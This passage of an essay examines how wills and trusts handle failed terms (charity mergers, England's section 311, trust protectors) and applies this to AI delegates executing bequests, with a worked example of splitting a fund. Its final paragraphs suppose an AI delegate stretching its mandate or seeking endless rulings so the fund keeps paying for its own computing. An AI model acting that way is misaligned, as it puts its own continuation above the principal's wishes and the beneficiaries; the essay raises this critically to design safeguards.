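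Arbel and Hoffman reply that the instability is smaller than it sounds. They reanalysed Choi's figures for one model on 2,000 rephrasings of each of five disputes. At most 1.8 per cent of the rephrasings changed the verdict in one dispute, at most 3.0 per cent in another, and between 2 and 9 per cent in a third. In the remaining two, the verdict was close to 50/50. They add that human readers varied about as much as the models or more.

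The comparison with people is fair, but it isn't very reassuring about failed terms, which are more likely to resemble the disputes where the model's verdicts varied. Even a small rate of change could matter if an agent keeps rereading the will. If the agent reread the will and decided afresh once a year, with a 3 per cent chance of a different verdict each time, the chance of at least one different verdict in 50 years would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent. The agent could avoid this by recording its first decision and its reasons, and changing the decision only when it had new evidence.

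A model can also consistently give one answer to a question that has no single answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a federal judge, Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to explore what "landscaping" means. The word can refer to improving how land looks, maintaining it, or altering it in other ways. If a model reports only one of these meanings, its user may never learn that there was a choice. A delegate asking what "Czechoslovakia" means in the library bequest needs a list of possible meanings before a recommendation.

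### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives a model a dead person's instruction whose central term no longer refers to anything, and as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to do so. The users in STALE are still alive and supply the evidence of change themselves. In Nakayashiki's experiments, the archive contains a record that settles the matter. The hidden terms in Arbel and Hoffman's study had a right answer to recover, but most failed gifts have no hidden clause to find, and neither did the contract between Oglebay Norton and Armco.

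Arbel and Hoffman also quote criticism from James Grimmelmann and colleagues, who argue that no experiment can show whether a model has interpreted a legal text correctly, because nobody has access to the right answer. Hiding a real clause avoids that objection for contracts. For wills, researchers could partly avoid it by working with living people. Each participant would write instructions and explain their reasons in ordinary letters. The researchers would later describe a merger, a split or an abolished cause, and ask what the participant now wanted. They would then give a model the instructions, the letters and the change, but not the participant's answer.

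Decided cases would be a weaker test because a model may have read the judgments during training, and because judges disagreed about Gurney's school and Betton's captives. The participants should include people with unusual wishes, since an average over people with conventional wishes could hide the failures that Arbel and Hoffman found. The scoring would also have to give credit to a model that reported two equally good candidates and asked for a ruling, which a multiple-choice test with one correct answer cannot do.

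## Instructions that provide for the failure of their own terms

A delegate that finds two equally good candidates can ask for a ruling only if somebody has the authority to give one. The principal can prepare for this by including a fallback in the instructions. A will can pass a gift to the named body's successor or to a substitute, explain the reason for the gift, or leave the choice to the executors. A trust can also give a living person the power to amend it. But a fallback can fail along with the term it was meant to replace, as happened with Standard Chartered's LIBOR-linked shares.

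### Successors and substitutes

A successor clause adds words such as "or whichever body has taken over its work" to the name of an institution. It works best when there is exactly one successor and the clause gives a test for identifying it. At Bakewell, where one body ran the hospital and another held some of the old charity's funds, the word "successor" alone would not have settled who should receive a legacy. The clause also gives no answer if the work has been divided equally between two bodies, or if the successor has closed too.

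A substitute clause names someone else to take a gift if the original recipient has died or ceased to exist. It needs a clear test for this, because the substitutes gain if the original recipient is ruled out. J. Ackerman Coles of New Jersey, who died in 1925, left income from his estate to twelve cousins and twelve charities, "or such of them as shall then be existent". In 1948 one of the charities, the Newark Orphan Asylum Association, merged with another children's charity. Lawyers for the six surviving cousins argued that the Association no longer existed and that its gift had failed.

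Freund (1952), in *Fidelity Union Trust Co. v. Ackerman*, accepted that a merged corporation is not, strictly speaking, "existent". But he did not believe that Coles had indulged in "such finicky legalism", and he gave the merged charity the Association's share. He added that cy-près would have produced the same result. That argument is weaker, because he also wrote that a legacy fails if the testator has specifically provided for the recipient's disappearance, and he did not explain why Coles's clause was not such a provision.

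The clause also covered only one kind of failure. Coles had left the charities money "for the upkeep and extension" of buildings, but one charity had since stopped housing orphans in lodging houses and begun placing them with foster families. The charities went to court five times for permission to spend the money on something other than buildings.

### A successor clause for every merged charity

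English charities kept legacies after a merger by leaving the old charity on the official register as a *shell charity*, which did no work but could receive gifts left to it by name and pass them on. The old name then still refers to something, but somebody has to prepare the shell's accounts every year. A shell can also defeat the wishes of a testator who wanted the gift to lapse if the charity merged.

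Parliament created a register of charity mergers in 2006 to make shell charities unnecessary. Once a merger was registered, a later gift to the closed charity would normally go to the charity that had received its assets. In effect, the law added a successor clause to people's wills. But a will's wording could prevent this, as it did in the will of Elizabeth Longman, who died in April 2008.

Longman had divided her residue among whichever of six charities were "in existence at the date of my death". If any of them had ceased to exist, amalgamated with another organisation or changed its name by then, another clause allowed her executors to give its share to any charitable institutions they chose. She asked them, without obliging them, to choose institutions with purposes as close as possible to those of the original charity.

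One of the six, the International Bible Society (UK), was unincorporated. In May 2007 it transferred all its assets to a new charitable company, IBS-STL. The merger went on the register in January 2008, and the old society ceased to exist the next month. After Longman's death, her executors decided that the company had broadly the same aims as the society and paid it £330,000. The company then became insolvent, with about £214,000 of the society's share still unpaid. If the statute applied, that money would go to the company's creditors.

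In *Berry v IBS-STL (UK) Ltd* (2012), the deputy judge, Donaldson, held that the statute did not apply. It covered a gift "expressed as a gift to" the charity that had closed. Longman had left her residue only to charities that existed when she died, so she had made no gift to the Bible society that the statute could pass on. Her other clause let the executors choose new recipients for the Bible society's share, which the remaining five charities would otherwise have divided. Donaldson approved the executors' choice.

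This was a good result for Longman, who presumably wanted to support Bible work rather than pay a company's debts. It also shows that discretion can deal with events a fixed rule doesn't anticipate. Neither the statute nor the will mentioned a successor's insolvency, and a clause leaving the share to "the society or its successor" would have sent the money to the creditors.

But Donaldson's reasoning also threatened gifts to solvent successors, because many wills require a charity to exist at the testator's death. A charity that had closed and relied on the register could now be worse off than one that had kept a shell charity. *Technical Issues in Charity Law* (2017), a report by the Law Commission, which reviews English law, concluded that such conditions were probably accidents of drafting. A testator who leaves money "to such of A, B and C as exist when I die" would be surprised that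 this differs in effect from a gift "to A, B and C". That is plausible for most wills, but less so for Longman's, which expressly mentioned amalgamation.

### The amended section 311

Parliament changed the rule, which is now in section 311 of the *Charities Act 2011*. A gift goes to the new charity if it would have gone to the old one had that charity still existed, and if it takes effect on or after the day the merger was registered. According to the *Explanatory Notes to the Charities Act 2022* (2022), the rule applies even when the will requires the charity to exist at the testator's death. It also applies to successive mergers, so if charity A merges into B, and B later merges into C, a gift to A goes to C. The new rule covers deaths on or after 7 March 2024, whatever the date of the will, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Legacies to merged charities and the Charities Act 2022*.

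It isn't obvious how the new rule would affect Longman's will. Her condition about the Bible society's existence would no longer keep the money from the company. But even if the society had still existed, it would have amalgamated, and she had told her executors what to do in that event. The Law Commission expected that testators could opt out by making a gift conditional on the charity not having merged, and her wording comes close to that. A testator who wants executors to have the final choice would be safer saying in the will that their choice applies despite section 311.

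The register has gaps too:

- The statutory definition requires a single charity to receive all of the closing charity's property (apart from any permanent endowment, which is money or property it may not freely spend). A charity that divided its work between two others would therefore not seem to qualify.
- According to the Charity Commission's *Guidance about the register of merged charities*, updated in July 2026, registration is usually voluntary, and the receiving charity has to apply. The Brooke Hospital for Animals did not register its 2002 move into a company until 2015.
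- A gift meant to be added to the old charity's permanent endowment does not pass to the new charity.
- The register of mergers was separate from the main register of charities. In 2017 the Law Commission warned that an executor might see that a charity had closed, not know about the other register, and assume that the gift had failed.

Midworth died too early for the new rule to apply, and the High Court of Justice saved the gift to the Brooke by treating it as a gift for a purpose. The judge thought *Berry* did not help, because Longman's executors had a discretion and Midworth's did not. This reads *Berry* narrowly, because that decision depended on the words "in existence" and Midworth's will had a similar condition.

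### Reasons and discretion

A stated reason can help with events that nobody foresaw, such as the reorganisation of St Luke's. The testator should put the reason in the will itself, because an English court may refuse to look at her letters.

A reason can have several parts, and later there may be no recipient that fits them all. If she gives because St Luke's treats children and charges them nothing, her executor may have to choose between a children's hospital that charges and a free clinic for adults. She could settle this by saying which part matters more to her. A reason can also be mistaken, for instance if the doctor who saved her son actually worked at the Infirmary. She should therefore say whether the gift depends on the reason being true or the reason is only meant to guide the executor.

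Longman left her executors free to choose, but they knew what she wanted them to aim for, and Donaldson noted that they had followed her wish closely. He also had no reason to think that either of them, a solicitor and an accountant, had a conflict of interest. Discretion depends on executors having both a known aim and no conflict of interest. If one of them had been a trustee of a rival Bible charity, the same clause would have let him favour it.

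The clause also gave the executors more power than she probably intended. Read literally, it let them redirect the share of a charity that had only changed its name. A drafter can avoid this by limiting the executors' discretion to cases where the work has stopped or where more than one body has a serious claim to be carrying it on.

### A living person with power to amend

A *trust protector* is someone, other than a trustee, who has powers under the trust over how it is run. These may include vetoing payments, replacing trustees or changing the terms. Briggs and Richards (2026), in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, trace the popularity of protectors in offshore trusts to the 1980s. Families were placing property in places such as Bermuda with trust companies that rarely knew them well, and a protector could be someone closer to the family.

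A protector who can amend the instructions has an advantage over any clause when their terms fail, because a living person can find out what has happened and rewrite them. But one side of a dispute may choose the protector. Zaven Minassian of Florida left property in trust for his wife, Paula, and whatever remained at her death was to go to his children. After he died in 2010, the children sued her for mismanaging it. During the lawsuit she used a clause in the trust to appoint a protector, who could "correct ambiguities that might otherwise require court construction". The protector amended the trust to state that the children's shares would belong to a new trust, created only after her death. This supported her argument that they had no right to sue over the existing one.

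The trial court rejected the amendment, but Warner (2014), in *Paula Minassian v, Rebecca Rachins and Rick Minassian*, upheld it. She found that the original wording was ambiguous, so the protector had the power to clarify it. As the lawyer who had drafted the trust, he was also well placed to know what Minassian had wanted. He testified that the couple's lives had revolved around horse racing and legal gambling, and that Minassian wanted his wife to be able to live as they had before. His knowledge is a good reason to hear him as a witness but a weaker reason to let him decide, because the wife, who was being sued, had appointed him and he was interpreting his own drafting. According to the legal website Midpage, a court held in a later appeal that the amendments had not removed the children's right to challenge how she ran the trust.

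In the Bermuda case, the trustees held property worth billions of pounds and proposed to divide it between two branches of a family, starting from a ratio of two to one. They needed the consent of the protectors, who thought the division unfair, but the trust deeds did not state the grounds on which protectors could refuse. Two Bermudian courts held that protectors could check only whether a proposal was lawful. On appeal to the Privy Council in London, Briggs and Richards concluded that protectors could also judge whether it was a good idea, provided that they were loyal to the beneficiaries, made no profit from their position and used the power for its proper purpose.

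That gives families more protection against poor decisions by trustees, but it can lead to deadlock. Briggs and Richards expected trustees and protectors to agree in most cases but thought this one might be an exception. If the protectors disagreed among themselves, the deeds allowed the trustees to go ahead after hearing their views. The deeds had no similar rule for a disagreement between the protectors and the trustees. The question of what the protectors were for had gone through three courts over five years.

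Some protectors have more freedom. A 2017 American Bar Association article explains that a power given to a particular friend may be personal, in which case the friend need not use it reasonably. The friend still may not contradict the settlor's clear instructions, but that limit gives little protection when a term has failed, because the instructions are no longer clear.

### Fallbacks that need fallbacks

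A fallback is also an instruction, so its terms can fail too. Midworth's choice of executors included the words "or its successor", but it failed because the successor firm had dissolved. She died in April 2022, and British Camelids obtained authority to administer the estate only in October 2024, though it is unclear how much of that delay the firm's dissolution caused.

Adding more names to a will helps less than one might expect, because similar institutions often change together. If each named recipient independently had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in any year, the chance that a recipient and two substitutes would all be gone after a century would be about 25 per cent, and with ten names it would be about 1 per cent. But a list of ten British voluntary hospitals would have given little protection against the state takeover of 1948.

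AI researchers have considered having agents ask their programmers when they are unsure how to apply their goals to a new model of the world. But if an agent recognises its programmers by a description that depends on carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may no longer be able to find them. A delegate that serves for decades could have the same trouble even if its model of physics never changes. The company that built it may have split or closed, its programmers may have died, and the people who now answer its messages may know nothing about the principal.

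For wills, the chain of fallbacks usually ends with a court. A court has authority even if the testator never named it, and the law provides for new judges when old ones leave. An AI delegate that controlled its own funds might have no such authority over it, so the principal would need to place it under one, for instance by having a trustee who answers to a court hold the money.

A fallback takes effect only when the delegate notices that a term has failed, so it is more useful with a checking rule like the one Nakayashiki tested.

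### A telephone company in two parts

An invented case shows how a delegate might choose when there is no usable fallback. A retired switchboard operator leaves £100,000 with an AI delegate to "fund operator training at the Severn Telephone Company". After her death, the company splits in two. Severn Networks keeps the training school and the emergency-call centre, while Severn Home takes the customer helplines and most of the former operators. Both companies train people to answer calls.

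From her letters, the delegate estimates a probability of 0.7 that Networks is the right recipient and 0.3 that Home is. Suppose first that the value of a payment is the fraction of her money that reaches the right company. If the delegate pays a fraction *x* to Networks and the rest to Home, the expected value is:

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

This is highest when x = 1, so the delegate should pay everything to Networks, which gives a value of 0.7. An equal split gives only 0.5.

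The delegate could also wait for a ruling. If this costs 5 per cent of the fund and the ruling is right 95 per cent of the time, the value is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Waiting is better than paying Networks at once if the ruling costs less than about 26 per cent of the fund. But legal costs don't shrink in proportion to the estate. If a ruling costs a fixed £20,000, waiting for one is worthwhile only for funds above £76,000.

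Dividing looks better if the first few thousand pounds do the most good, perhaps by paying for a teacher whom the company would otherwise lack. Suppose the value is the *square root* of the share that reaches the right company, so that a quarter of the money achieves half as much as all of it. The expected value is then:

0.7√x + 0.3√(1 − x)

At the best split, moving another pound from one company to the other does not change this total. That happens when 0.7/√x = 0.3/√(1 − x), so the payments are in the ratio 0.7² to 0.3², or 49 to 9. Networks receives about 84.5 per cent and Home about 15.5 per cent.

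| What the delegate does | Value if it is proportional to the share | Value if it is the square root of the share |
|---|---|---|
| Pays everything to Networks | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Divides the money equally | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Pays 84.5 per cent to Networks and 15.5 per cent to Home | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Waits for a ruling, then pays the company it favours | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Asking for a ruling is the best option in both columns, provided the ruling is cheap and the person giving it is usually right. If nobody can give such a ruling, the choice between acting and dividing the fund depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful and on the wording of the instructions. Dividing the fund could be a breach if the instructions say to keep it in one place, as with the ban on spending the library money outside Czechoslovakia.

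### What the sum leaves out

The probabilities make sense only if there is a right answer. Perhaps there is one, because the operator cared about emergency calls and would have chosen Networks at once. But if she had never distinguished the emergency-call centre from the helplines, there may be no fact about which company she meant, much as Field thought there was no fact about which kind of mass Newton meant. In that case "0.7" is not the probability of anything, and it makes no sense to say that a ruling is right 95 per cent of the time.

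A ruling could still be useful because it would end the dispute and make somebody answerable for the decision, but it would not score 0.90 for discovering her wish. Equal division would also look better than it does in the table, because the delegate would be treating two equally good claims alike instead of hedging between a right answer and a wrong one. Before choosing, the delegate could safely do anything that complies with the instructions under both readings, such as asking both companies what training they offer.

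The calculation also assumes that she would have wanted one of the two companies to have the money. She may have been loyal to the old company and preferred her family to either part of it. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4 for Networks, 0.2 for Home and 0.4 for her family. Then ending the mandate and letting the money go to her family is as good as paying Networks. A delegate that considered only the companies would rescale their probabilities to 0.67 and 0.33, and would miss that stopping was an equally good option.

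A delegate may have a motive for that oversight. If the fund pays for an AI delegate's computing, the delegate keeps running only while the fund has money. It could read "fund operator training" as a direction to make small grants every year for ever, although a single payment would fit the words just as well, or it could keep asking for further rulings. This could happen even if the AI does not want to survive, because its makers might have trained it mostly on examples of trusts that continued. Human trustees who charge annual fees face a similar temptation, which is partly why the law restricts trustees' profits and conflicts of interest.

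The principal can reduce the danger by having someone who gains nothing from either answer decide whether to stop, and by naming who should receive what is left. A final date would also help. If the operator had directed the delegate to pay out everything within 20 years of her death, the delegate might still have chosen the wrong company, but it could not have used the uncertainty as a reason to continue indefinitely.
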